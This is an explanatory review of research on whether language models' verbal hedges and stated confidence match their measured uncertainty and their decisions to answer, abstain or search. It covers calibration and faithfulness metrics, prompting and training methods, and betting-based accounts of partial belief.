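# Whether language models' verbal hedges match the probabilities implied by their choices

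## Partial belief, hedges and choices

A language model can indicate how sure it is of an answer through words such as "probably" or "I think", and through choices such as whether to bet on the answer, decline to give one, or look the matter up first. The two indications do not always agree. Suppose a user asks a model who directed *Fight Club*, and the model replies that it was probably David Fincher. The user then offers a quiz rule: the model can submit its answer, gaining 1 point if it is right and losing 10 if it is wrong, or withhold it and score 0. The model submits. Readers tend to take "probably" to mean about 70%, the median in a survey that *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces. At 70%, submitting loses 2.3 points on average, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. Submitting scores better on average than withholding only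 if the answer has a better than 10 in 11 chance of being right, or about 91%, so the model's choice fits a higher probability than its wording does.

The quiz rule comes from *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. The researchers asked each model to state its confidence as a number, but did not study the hedges it used without being asked. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), researchers have generally examined hedging, requested confidence and refusals to answer separately.

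### Belief in degrees

Someone may be nearly certain that a train leaves at nine and only fairly confident that it will arrive on time. Philosophers call belief that comes in degrees partial belief, or credence, and usually represent it by a probability between 0 and 1. On the usual understanding, which Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, set out, credences are mental states that explain what people do, in combination with how much they value the possible outcomes. (Whether language models have any such states is in dispute, but the measurements below can go ahead without an answer.)

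A partial belief ought to show up in both what a person asserts and what they choose. Someone who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film will, if they are being careful, say "probably Fincher" rather than just "Fincher". A sensible chooser also gives more weight to a possibility the likelier they think it is. The philosopher Frank Ramsey built his account of partial belief in the 1920s on this link, as it appears in betting. Inferring a probability from a choice also requires a utility function, which is a numerical description of how much an agent values each outcome. The implied probability is the probability, or range of probabilities, that would make the choice the best one for an agent with that utility function. In the quiz, submitting implies a probability of 91% or more and withholding implies 91% or less, provided that the model cares only about points. Withholding is a form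 of abstention, which means declining to answer, or handing the question on, when that option is on offer.

### Three verbal measures, two from the output distribution

A hedge, or epistemic marker, is a word or phrase that weakens the assertion it appears in. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) lists verbs ("think", "believe"), modal verbs ("might") and adverbs ("probably") among such markers. A hedge bears on partial belief only when it lowers the speaker's commitment to a statement, as "I think" does. Linguists distinguish such hedges from phrases like "sort of", which make the statement's content less exact, and *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) adds that hedges may also serve politeness.

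Users see a model's unprompted hedges in its replies, but some replies contain none, and researchers must then decide what an unhedged statement conveys. To get an answer every time, researchers ask for stated confidence, which is the degree of certainty a model reports when asked, either as a number or as a label from an ordered list. A list such as "unlikely, possible, likely, very likely" shows which labels are stronger but not what probability each one stands for. A number gives the probability directly, but most users never ask for one, so findings about requested numbers may not apply to unprompted hedges.

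A model produces all three in the same way. It works with tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given "Who directed *Fight Club*?", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one by a lottery weighted by those probabilities. In Keeling and Street's example the lottery yields "David". The software appends that token to the text, the model computes a fresh set of probabilities, and out comes "Fincher". The word "probably" is a token in this lottery like any other, and so are the digits of "70%". Nothing in the procedure itself ties the chance of writing "probably" to the chance of writing "Fincher"; whether they move together depends on what the model picked up in training. (For the same reason a model may report 70% on one occasion and 85% on the next.)

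The other two measures do not rely on what the model writes about its own certainty. Token confidence is the probability of the model's chosen answer under its output distribution. For a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of the letter it picks. Longer answers are harder to measure because the same claim can be worded in many ways, and the probability is divided among them. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, handle this by asking the model whether its own answer is true, allowing only T or F, and computing $P(T)/(P(T)+P(F))$. If the model gives 0.60 to T and 0.20 to F, its token confidence is 0.75. Researchers often rescale such figures to fit the model's accuracy. They also need access to the probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model do not always provide.

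Sampling consistency can be measured just by asking a model the same question repeatedly. It is the share of the answers that agree with, or do not contradict, a given answer. If a model answers "Fincher" 40 times out of 100, "Sofia Coppola" 35 times and "Quentin Tarantino" 25 times, the sampling consistency of "Fincher" is 0.40. Pal and colleagues drew 100 answers and counted those with the same meaning as the model's default answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, drew 20 and counted those that did not contradict the default answer. The two rules can give different scores. If a model says Barack Obama was born in "Honolulu" half the time and in "Hawaii" the other half, it scores 1 under Yona, Aharoni and Geva's rule, but could score near 0.5 under Pal and colleagues' rule if the two answers are judged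 to differ in meaning.

### Calibration, faithfulness and action consistency

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so if it is perfectly calibrated, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Faithfulness is how well the certainty its words express matches its own certainty, whether or not the answer is right. Action consistency is how well its choices match the confidence it states or is measured to have.

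Calibration, faithfulness and action consistency can give different results for the same model, as an invented example shows. A model answers ten questions, says "probably" each time, and gives 70% whenever it is asked for a number. Seven answers are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Researchers then ask it each question 20 more times and get the same answer every time. The model fails on faithfulness because its words express a confidence of about 0.7 while its sampling consistency is 1.0. Next, the same questions are used in a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, takes off 10 for a wrong one, and scores a withheld answer as 0. The model submits all ten answers and scores 7 − 30 = −23, when withholding them all would have scored 0. Submitting was the wrong choice every time if its confidence is taken to be the stated 70%, but the right choice every time if it is taken to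 be the sampling consistency of 1.0. Researchers who assess action consistency therefore have to specify which measure of confidence they are comparing the choices with.

With different numbers the same model could be faithful and badly calibrated. Let the repeated answers agree 14 times in 20, and let only four of the original ten be right. "Probably" now fits the model's own uncertainty and overstates its accuracy. Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is the more attainable aim, since a model may have no means of telling which of its claims are true, while its own uncertainty is in principle always available to it. Their thought experiment is a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy forums and is very confident of them. Calibration would require it to hedge those claims heavily, and the hedges would then misrepresent its confidence. (A user who wants to know whether the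 claim is true may still prefer the calibrated version.)

Yona and colleagues score faithfulness as one minus the average gap between the probability a reader would give a claim from the reply alone and the model's sampling consistency on that claim. In the ten-question case, the gap is always 0.3, so the score is 0.7. The reader's probability depends on how words are mapped to numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) places "possible" between 0.40 and 0.55, "likely" between 0.55 and 0.70, and "certain" above 0.90. In its example of a failure, a model is asked who pushed the *Sesame Street* character Big Bird. The model's probability for Elmo is roughly in the "possible" range, but its replies blaming Elmo sound certain.

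For calibration the usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k)-\mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of answers in bin $k$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, which is low.

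A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this separation. It is the probability that a signal ranks a random positive case (here, a right answer) above a random negative one (a wrong answer), with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example just given, the AUROC is 0.62, which is not much better than guessing. A model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

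Real models can also be well calibrated but act inconsistently with the probabilities they state, or the reverse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Wang and colleagues found that the probabilities GPT-5-nano gave on request had an ECE of 0.088, among the best of their ten models. Its decisions to answer or abstain matched the best policy for those probabilities only 57.0% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Gemini-2.5-Flash had a worse ECE, 0.164, but its decisions matched 88.5% of the time. This match rate somewhat overstates how well the model used its confidence to decide, because its average stated confidence was 96%. A model that reports 96% on every question and always answers is consistent at any penalty up to about 24 points, even if it ignores the penalty.

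Pal and colleagues report a similar split between ways of measuring confidence in seven models from the GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The numbers models gave when asked for their confidence were far better calibrated than token confidence, with an average ECE of 0.127 against 0.428. But they were less consistent with what the models did, scoring 0.361 against 0.472 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of experiments; token confidence was also used in a task where users challenge the model's answers.

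### Readers and software

A person who reads "probably" in a reply usually has no other sign of the model's confidence. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how well unprompted hedges signal errors. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B). Each model got every question once in full and once without the detail that identifies its subject, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?". They compared hedges only with correctness and did not measure the models' own uncertainty. Hedges carried some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but the AUROC of the wording as a sign of error was only 0.56. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, so a user who double-checked only the hedged answers would have missed them.

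Two features of the study may exaggerate this. The instructions called for concise answers, which probably discourages hedging. The coding scheme put "likely" in the same middle category as a plain statement, so some of the "unhedged" errors may have contained a word most people would call a hedge. Hedges are also hard to code. The two raters' first attempt gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.498, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed completely only after rereading the definitions and scoring again.

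Readers also differ in the probabilities they attach to hedges. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 studies of how people turn such words into numbers, and cite one in which estimates for "likely" ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. Kucharski quizzed over 5,000 people for *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* and found the widest spread for "realistic possibility", which British officials define as a 40–50% chance. Somebody who takes "probably" to mean 92% would see nothing odd in the model's decision to submit its *Fight Club* answer. Comparing a hedge with an implied probability therefore requires a range for the hedge, and a modest gap between the two may come from how the reader interprets the hedge.

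Software can apply a fixed rule to a model's stated confidence, such as releasing the answer if the confidence is at least 91% and otherwise sending the question to a person. Wang and colleagues tried a rule of this kind, replacing each model's own decision about whether to answer with the best decision given its stated confidence. On GPQA Diamond, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from 0.156 to 0.264. But the rule depends on the stated confidence being accurate. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, GPT-4.1-mini's average stated confidence was 91% and its ECE was 0.841. With penalties of 10 points or more, the rule improved its score from −0.853 to −0.169, which is still worse than the 0 it would have got by abstaining every time.

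An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine. It makes many of its choices before any program checks its stated confidence. A developer who tests that confidence on a question set, then relies on the agent to search whenever its confidence is low, assumes action consistency. Pal and colleagues found cases where models with access to a search tool had near-zero confidence in their own answer but did not search.

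## Whether hedges follow the model's own uncertainty

Researchers have to turn a hedge into a number before they can compare it with a model's own uncertainty or with one of its choices. Some look the word up on a scale based on surveys of what people think such words mean. Others ask a second language model, the judge, how sure the sentence sounds.

### Putting a number on a hedge

Vogel and colleagues' meta-analysis of such surveys covers 35 expressions, and Eikema and colleagues drew on it for a scale of nine. The first four are "impossible" (up to 0.10), "almost impossible", "unlikely" and "somewhat doubtful", in steps of 0.10. The other five are "possible", "likely", "quite likely" (0.70 to 0.80), "very likely" (0.80 to 0.90) and "certain" (above 0.90). On this scale, a model that submits its answer in the *Fight Club* quiz should call it "certain", because submitting is worthwhile only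 above 91%. Anyone can check a scale like this, but it has no entry for "I think" or for longer hedges such as "I think it was Fincher, though I may be mixing up two films".

A judge can score sentences of that kind. Yona and colleagues had Gemini Ultra read each question and reply, and estimate how probable a reader would find the claim from the reply alone. To test the judge, they added known hedges to 100 answers and compared its average scores with survey results, which broadly agreed. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, ran a similar check on 300 answers and found a correlation of only 0.21 between the 2024 scoring set-up and human ratings. Their own prompt, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, reached 0.67. (They do not list Gemini Ultra among the judges they tried, so the low figure may not apply to the original combination.)

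Later judges did better. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings of short texts. Eikema and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between GPT-5's scores and their own labels, but the test was easy because they ran it on a model they had trained to use the phrases on their scale. Differences of a few hundredths between faithfulness scores, especially older ones, could easily be noise from the judge.

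The same hedge can express different probabilities, which would be a problem even for a perfect judge. A doctor who says a rash "may" be an allergy and an engineer who says a bridge "may" collapse probably have different probabilities in mind, because people mention a possible disaster even when it is much less likely. People also hedge to be polite. "I think you have the wrong date" is often a courteous way of saying something the speaker is sure of, and a model that learned to hedge from sentences like that would hedge even when it was confident.

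A hedge can describe the speaker's own knowledge or the state of the evidence. Someone who says "I am unsure who won the match" lacks information they could get by looking up the result. But a speaker can be quite sure that "it is uncertain who will win the match", because that statement is about the evidence. If a model replies "it is uncertain" 20 times out of 20, its sampling consistency is 1, but a judge may score the reply as doubtful. Yona and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by leaving out ambiguous questions, so that disagreement among a model's answers would reflect gaps in its knowledge.

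*Consistent but Miscalibrated* removed the model's own uncertainty from the comparison by having nine models describe simulated predictions. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4 and seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They saw 100 predictions at a time and gave each batch a label from each of two seven-step lists, one for likelihood ("exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain") and one for how firm the prediction was ("completely uncertain" to "completely certain"). They mostly gave the same label to the same input, but the order of their labels did not reliably match the order of the numbers, and they did much worse on firmness than on likelihood. Whether the predictions concerned floods or restaurants could also change the results.

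When the models were given the summary figures instead of having to work them out from the predictions, they became less sensitive to the setting but still chose labels poorly. This suggests that they have trouble choosing words, which could make a model's hedges inaccurate even if it had perfect access to its own uncertainty. The test may partly explain the poor results on firmness, though. For predictions centred near 0.45, the loosest batches had a standard deviation of about 0.07 and the tightest about 0.016. Many people would call all of these batches fairly certain, but the scoring rule penalised models for leaving labels unused.

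### The faithfulness score, step by step

Suppose a model replies "I think Barack Obama was born in 1961". In Yona and colleagues' procedure, the judge extracts the claim, that Obama was born in 1961, and scores how decisive the wording is, say 0.70. It then checks the model's 20 repeated answers for contradictions. If 5 give another year, the model's confidence is 0.75, and the faithfulness of the reply is 1 − |0.70 − 0.75| = 0.95. For a reply with several claims, faithfulness is the average of the claims' scores.

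Averaging faithfulness over all replies would give confident models high scores even if they never hedged. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 on every reply, so each reply's faithfulness equals its confidence, and such a model would score 0.9 if its average confidence were 0.9. Yona and colleagues therefore sort replies into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bins with equal weight. On the resulting metric, which they call conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), a model that never hedges scores about 0.5.

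Eikema and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of any model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence. That is right for a model that never hedges but wrong for one that always hedges in the same way. If the decisiveness is fixed at $d$ and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the score is

$$1-\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}$$

which is 0.50 for $d=1$, 0.71 for $d=0.7$ and 0.75 for $d=0.5$. A model that put "probably" into every answer would score about 0.71, and its readers would have no idea which answers were shaky. A score in the low 0.70s therefore shows little unless there is also evidence that the hedges get stronger as confidence falls.

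### What the scores showed in 2024 and 2025

Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and three sizes of the first Gemini model (Nano, Pro and Ultra). The questions came from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and works, and from Natural Questions, which collects real user queries. When the prompt asked only for a full answer in at most one sentence, none of the models hedged, and the scores ran from 0.52 to 0.57. The one-sentence limit may have discouraged hedging. Even the most confident model averaged only about 0.8 confidence on PopQA, so all the models had uncertainty they could have expressed.

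The researchers then told the models to hedge when uncertain. Gemini Ultra's score rose to 0.70 on PopQA but only to 0.59 on Natural Questions. GPT-4's best score was 0.63, with examples in the prompt. The models now hedged some answers, but often the wrong ones, so their decisiveness correlated only weakly with their confidence even in the best cases.

These models are long out of date, but a much larger study a year later found the same pattern. MetaFaith, by Liu and colleagues, tested 16 models, including GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Tulu models, on ten datasets ranging from trivia to mathematics. Average scores ran from 0.36 to 0.54 when the models were not asked to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple requests for each dataset. The wording of the request made little difference. Across datasets, the correlation between a model's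 average decisiveness and its average confidence was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models.

The scores well below 0.5 may be unreliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini both score 0.00 on HaluEval, a hallucination dataset. For a model that never hedges, a true score of 0.00 would mean that its repeated answers never agreed with the first. The formula may partly explain these scores, since Gani and colleagues point out that it is unstable when confidence bins contain few or no replies.

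Liu and colleagues then tried twelve more elaborate prompts, using techniques such as giving worked examples, assigning a persona or offering a reward. These improved average scores by at most 0.08. Their own method, which gives the paper its name, works better. It uses a strong model to write a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) telling the model being tested that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. The most effective version also includes examples of hedging language. On PopQA this raised GPT-4o-Mini from 0.57 to 0.75, Gemini 2.0 Flash from 0.60 to about 0.73, and Llama-3.1-70B from 0.53 to about 0.73. In 83% of comparisons, human raters preferred the new replies to those produced by a simple request to hedge.

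At least half of the improvement came from the examples of hedges in the prompts. When the researchers kept those examples but removed everything about self-knowledge, GPT-4o-Mini still scored about 0.69, Llama-3.1-70B 0.69 and Gemini 0.67. A model could score 0.75 by sounding 50% sure of everything. GPT-4o-Mini's highest score only equals that, and all the other scores are below it. The prompts may have taught the models when to hedge, or they may just have made them hedge more, so the improvement doesn't establish that the models can consult their own uncertainty once told that they can.

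### Whether a model has its own scale

So far the hedges have been read the way a person would read them. A model might use "perhaps" for things it is nearly sure of, and score badly for it, but do so every time. Somebody who knew the model's habits could then still work out its confidence from its words. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this with a quantity they call marker internal confidence. It is the average sampling consistency of the sentences in which a model uses a given marker:

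$$\mathrm{MIC}_{E,M,D}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i}\sum_{l}\mathbb{1}[E\in s_{i,l}]\,\mathrm{conf}_M(s_{i,l})$$

Here $E$ is the marker, $M$ the model and $D$ the dataset, and $s_{i,l}$ is the $l$-th sentence in the model's reply to question $i$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the sentence contains the marker and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{conf}_M$ is the sentence's sampling consistency, and $S$ is the number of sentences that contain the marker.

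Take a model that writes "perhaps" in four sentences:

- "Perhaps Fincher directed it": 19 of 20 repeated replies are consistent with this, so its confidence is 0.95.
- "The capital is perhaps Canberra": 18 of 20, or 0.90.
- "Perhaps the battle took place in 1415": 15 of 20, or 0.75.
- "The author was perhaps Norwegian": 12 of 20, or 0.60.

The marker internal confidence of "perhaps" is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.80. Most readers would guess a much lower figure, but the difference would do no harm if the figure held steady and other markers had clearly different ones. Anyone who used 0.80 for "perhaps" in all four sentences would be off by an average of 12.5 percentage points.

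Liu and Cohan calculated these values for 13 models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, three sizes of GPT-5, five Qwen3 models and two Llama models) on 11 datasets. The models hedged because they were prompted to. Their instructions were to answer briefly and, when uncertain, to use at most one marker per sentence. Liu and Cohan counted only markers that appeared at least ten times, and they treated the absence of a hedge as a separate marker.

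Within a dataset, the values were fairly steady. A marker's value from one set of questions predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. Using values from a different dataset raised the error to between 0.12 and 0.29; for GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Much of the shift seems to follow how hard the questions are. For seven of the 13 models, a marker's value on a dataset correlated above 0.6 with the model's accuracy there. "I think" therefore goes with more confidence on an easy quiz than on a hard one, and readers cannot correct for this unless they know how hard the model finds the subject.

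The markers also had similar values to one another. Liu and Cohan measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Within a dataset it averaged between 0.08 and 0.29, depending on the model. If a model's markers average 0.80, a coefficient of 0.17 means they are typically about 14 points from that average. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a coefficient of 0.08, which would mean about 6 points. These two models had the lowest prediction errors of the 13, but this is somewhat less impressive because confidence is easy to predict when every marker stands for nearly the same level.

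The markers may have crowded together because the models were confident about nearly everything. Liu and Cohan reply that confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task. That doesn't fully rule out the explanation, because confidence could still have been close to 1 for most sentences. They also found that the larger models' markers tended to fall into several distinct groups, while the smaller models' markers had one main cluster.

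A model whose "probably" stands for more confidence than its "maybe" on one dataset usually keeps that order on others, and the average rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Much of this consistency comes from including unhedged sentences in the ranking. Without them, the rank correlation drops from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.46 to 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-1.7B is an exception and stays at about 0.78. For most of the models in this comparison, whether the model hedged at all is informative, and its choice of hedge adds much less.

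Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models, and the models' markers moved closer together. Llama-3.1-8B's coefficient of variation fell from 0.29 to 0.13 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.22 to 0.15. This would be expected if the prompt mainly makes models hedge all their answers more. A model could also get this result by keeping a few markers and using each more aptly, so the drop isn't proof, but it makes the improved MetaFaith scores less convincing.

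### Requested numbers and reasoning traces

Stated confidence shows a similar crowding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, studied numerical ratings rather than hedges. They asked 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On eight classification tasks, the average correlation between these ratings and token confidence across individual answers was only 0.135.

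The correlation is higher, at 0.48, when the results for each combination of model, task and prompt are averaged into a single point. A developer who looked only at these averages might use the ratings in place of token confidence, then find that they hardly helped identify which answers to check.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to ratings that cluster near the top of the scale. Smaller base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, often gave an 8 or a 10 regardless of the question. Larger base models used more of the scale, and their ratings followed token confidence more closely. In instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, token confidence is often close to 1 and varies little, so a low correlation does not show that the ratings fail to reflect the model's uncertainty. These models' ratings were still less useful as probabilities, with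 an average ECE of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the base models. Adding praise or criticism to the prompt could raise the ratings without bringing them closer to token confidence.

The comparisons so far each use one measure of confidence, but the results depend heavily on which measure is chosen. Gani and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. They scored how decisive each step sounded and compared it with three estimates of the model's confidence in that step. The first used token probabilities, and the second combined those with the model's internal activations. For the third, they cut the chain off before the step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted the continuations consistent with the original step.

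The three estimates of confidence often disagreed about the same text. On Humanity's Last Exam, the steps written by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, had an average decisiveness of 0.545. Its average confidence was 0.607 by token probabilities, 0.700 by repeated continuations and 0.820 by the estimate that used activations. The model's wording is about as decisive as the token figure implies it should be, but far too hesitant if the activation figure is right. Judged by accuracy alone, the wording is much too decisive, since the model got only 11.2% of the questions right. The token figure also depends on an arbitrary scaling step, in which the researchers divide a raw score by 8 and cap the result at 1. A different divisor would change the gap between decisiveness and confidence even if the model stayed the same.

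Gani and colleagues tested seven models, from 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion, on mathematics, science, law and puzzles. Reasoning training did not by itself bring the models' wording closer to any of the estimates. The prompts that had improved ordinary models' scores, including a MetaFaith prompt, mostly did not help.

### Training a model to hedge

If models hedge badly because they have never seen good examples, training should help more than prompting. Eikema and colleagues' method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds such examples from a model's own answers. They asked a model each question ten times, measured how much each answer agreed with the other nine, and looked up the hedge for that level of agreement on their nine-step scale. A helper model added the hedge to the answer. They then trained the original model on the hedged answers, without needing to check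 whether the answers were true.

On PopQA, this raised the cMFG of OLMo2-7B from 0.53 to 0.79, of OLMo2-13B from 0.52 to 0.78 and of Tülu3-8B from 0.52 to 0.71. Asking the untrained models to hedge had raised it to between 0.55 and 0.59. OLMo2-13B scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two datasets it had not trained on. Its accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points compared with the same prompt before training. Both OLMo models' PopQA scores are above the 0.75 that a model can get by hedging everything equally, and the models vary their hedges with the question, so their hedges seem to track their own consistency.

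The training changed how the model words its guesses but didn't teach it to stop guessing, so some of its answers are strange. The trained OLMo2-13B put "impossible" into 33.9% of its PopQA answers and "almost impossible" into another 20.3%. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replies that it is unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. This is roughly right by the scale, since the model names Elsley in two of the five further answers that the researchers print and a different person in each of the other three. But a person with so little confidence in a name would say "I don't know", and a reader could easily take "it is impossible that X directed it" to mean that the model knows X didn't.

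In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to attach a confidence number to every sentence, then have a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, turn the numbers into hedges. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score depends on how close the numbers are to the model's sampling consistency, as well as on accuracy, calibration and format.

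The metacognitive feedback is an addition to this. The model also has to predict what share of its confidence numbers are close to its sampling consistency. Writing $F_{\text{pred}}$ for the prediction and $F_{\text{gold}}$ for the true share, the researchers compute

$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

If a reply is more faithful than its group's average, training multiplies its credit for faithfulness by $1+Z$, where $Z$ is higher when the model more accurately predicts what share of the reply's numbers are close enough. For example, if four of a reply's five numbers are close enough, the true share is 0.8. A prediction of 0.7 gives $Z=0.99$ and multiplies the credit by 1.99, while a prediction of 0.2 gives $Z=0.64$ and multiplies it by 1.64. Replies that are less faithful than average get no such adjustment, so a model cannot make up for bad numbers by correctly predicting that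 they are bad.

The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. They scored faithfulness with a revised cMFG that averages only over the range of confidence a model actually shows. These are the averages for two of the models:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, faithfulness | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
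| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Reinforcement learning without the feedback (numbers) | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Reinforcement learning with the feedback (numbers) | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| The same, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Larger commercial models did worse, even with a MetaFaith prompt: GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. The feedback made a very large difference to Qwen3-8B and a moderate one to Llama. The trained models also did about equally well at low and high confidence, which a model that hedged everything the same way could not do.

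The table may misstate the size of Llama's improvement from 0.60 to 0.84. The ten dataset scores behind the untrained model's 0.60 are identical to those in the MetaFaith study, which used the older cMFG formula, so the two figures may have been calculated with different formulas. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning does not have this problem.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writes the hedges, and the trained model supplies only the numbers. A user of the combined system gets faithful hedges, but the experiment does not show that Llama or Qwen would choose the right words on its own. Eikema and colleagues took care to leave the model's answers unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning can close the gap between the numbers and the consistency of the answers by changing either one. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.41, so its answers changed too.

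### Whether the choices change as well

None of these experiments set a model's unprompted hedges against a bet, a search or any other choice. Nor did the researchers who improved hedging, by prompts or by training, test whether the models then chose differently. Liu and colleagues suggest that their training may lead to more reliable abstention but do not test it.

The closest thing to a choice in these experiments is a refusal to answer, but the scoring leaves refusals out because they contain no claim to score. In Yona and colleagues' tests, models declined about 1% of questions under the plain prompt and 10% when told to hedge if uncertain, so the instruction that produced hedges also led to more refusals. The declined questions were probably among those on which the models were least sure. By requiring answers to these questions and measuring confidence on them separately, the researchers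 could have seen whether the models declined the ones they would otherwise have hedged most heavily.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would allow a more direct test, because it changes a model's hedges but barely changes its distribution of answers. Researchers could give OLMo2-13B the quiz with the 10-point penalty before and after the training. If the model still submitted answers that it now describes as almost impossible, the training would have changed its hedges but not its choices. If it began to withhold those answers, that would be evidence that a model's hedges can affect its choices.

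## How a probability is inferred from a choice

Comparing a model's hedges with its choices requires a rule for turning a choice into a probability. The usual rule goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" and to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who reached a similar view independently. Both measured a person's degree of belief by the odds at which they will bet. If someone would pay up to 70 cents, but no more, for a ticket that pays $1 if David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and nothing otherwise, they believe to degree 0.7 that he did. De Finetti equated the degree of belief with this price. Ramsey thought the method sound but inexact, partly because an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and partly because some people are eager or reluctant to gamble.

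### The Dutch book argument

The Dutch book argument gives a reason why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. The agent will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells the agent both tickets collects $1.02 and pays back $1 whether or not the statement is true. If the two beliefs were 0.49 each, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from the agent instead and again make 2 cents.

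A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Prices allow a Dutch book if and only if they break the rules of probability, given some restrictions on which bets count. De Finetti called prices that allow no Dutch book coherent.

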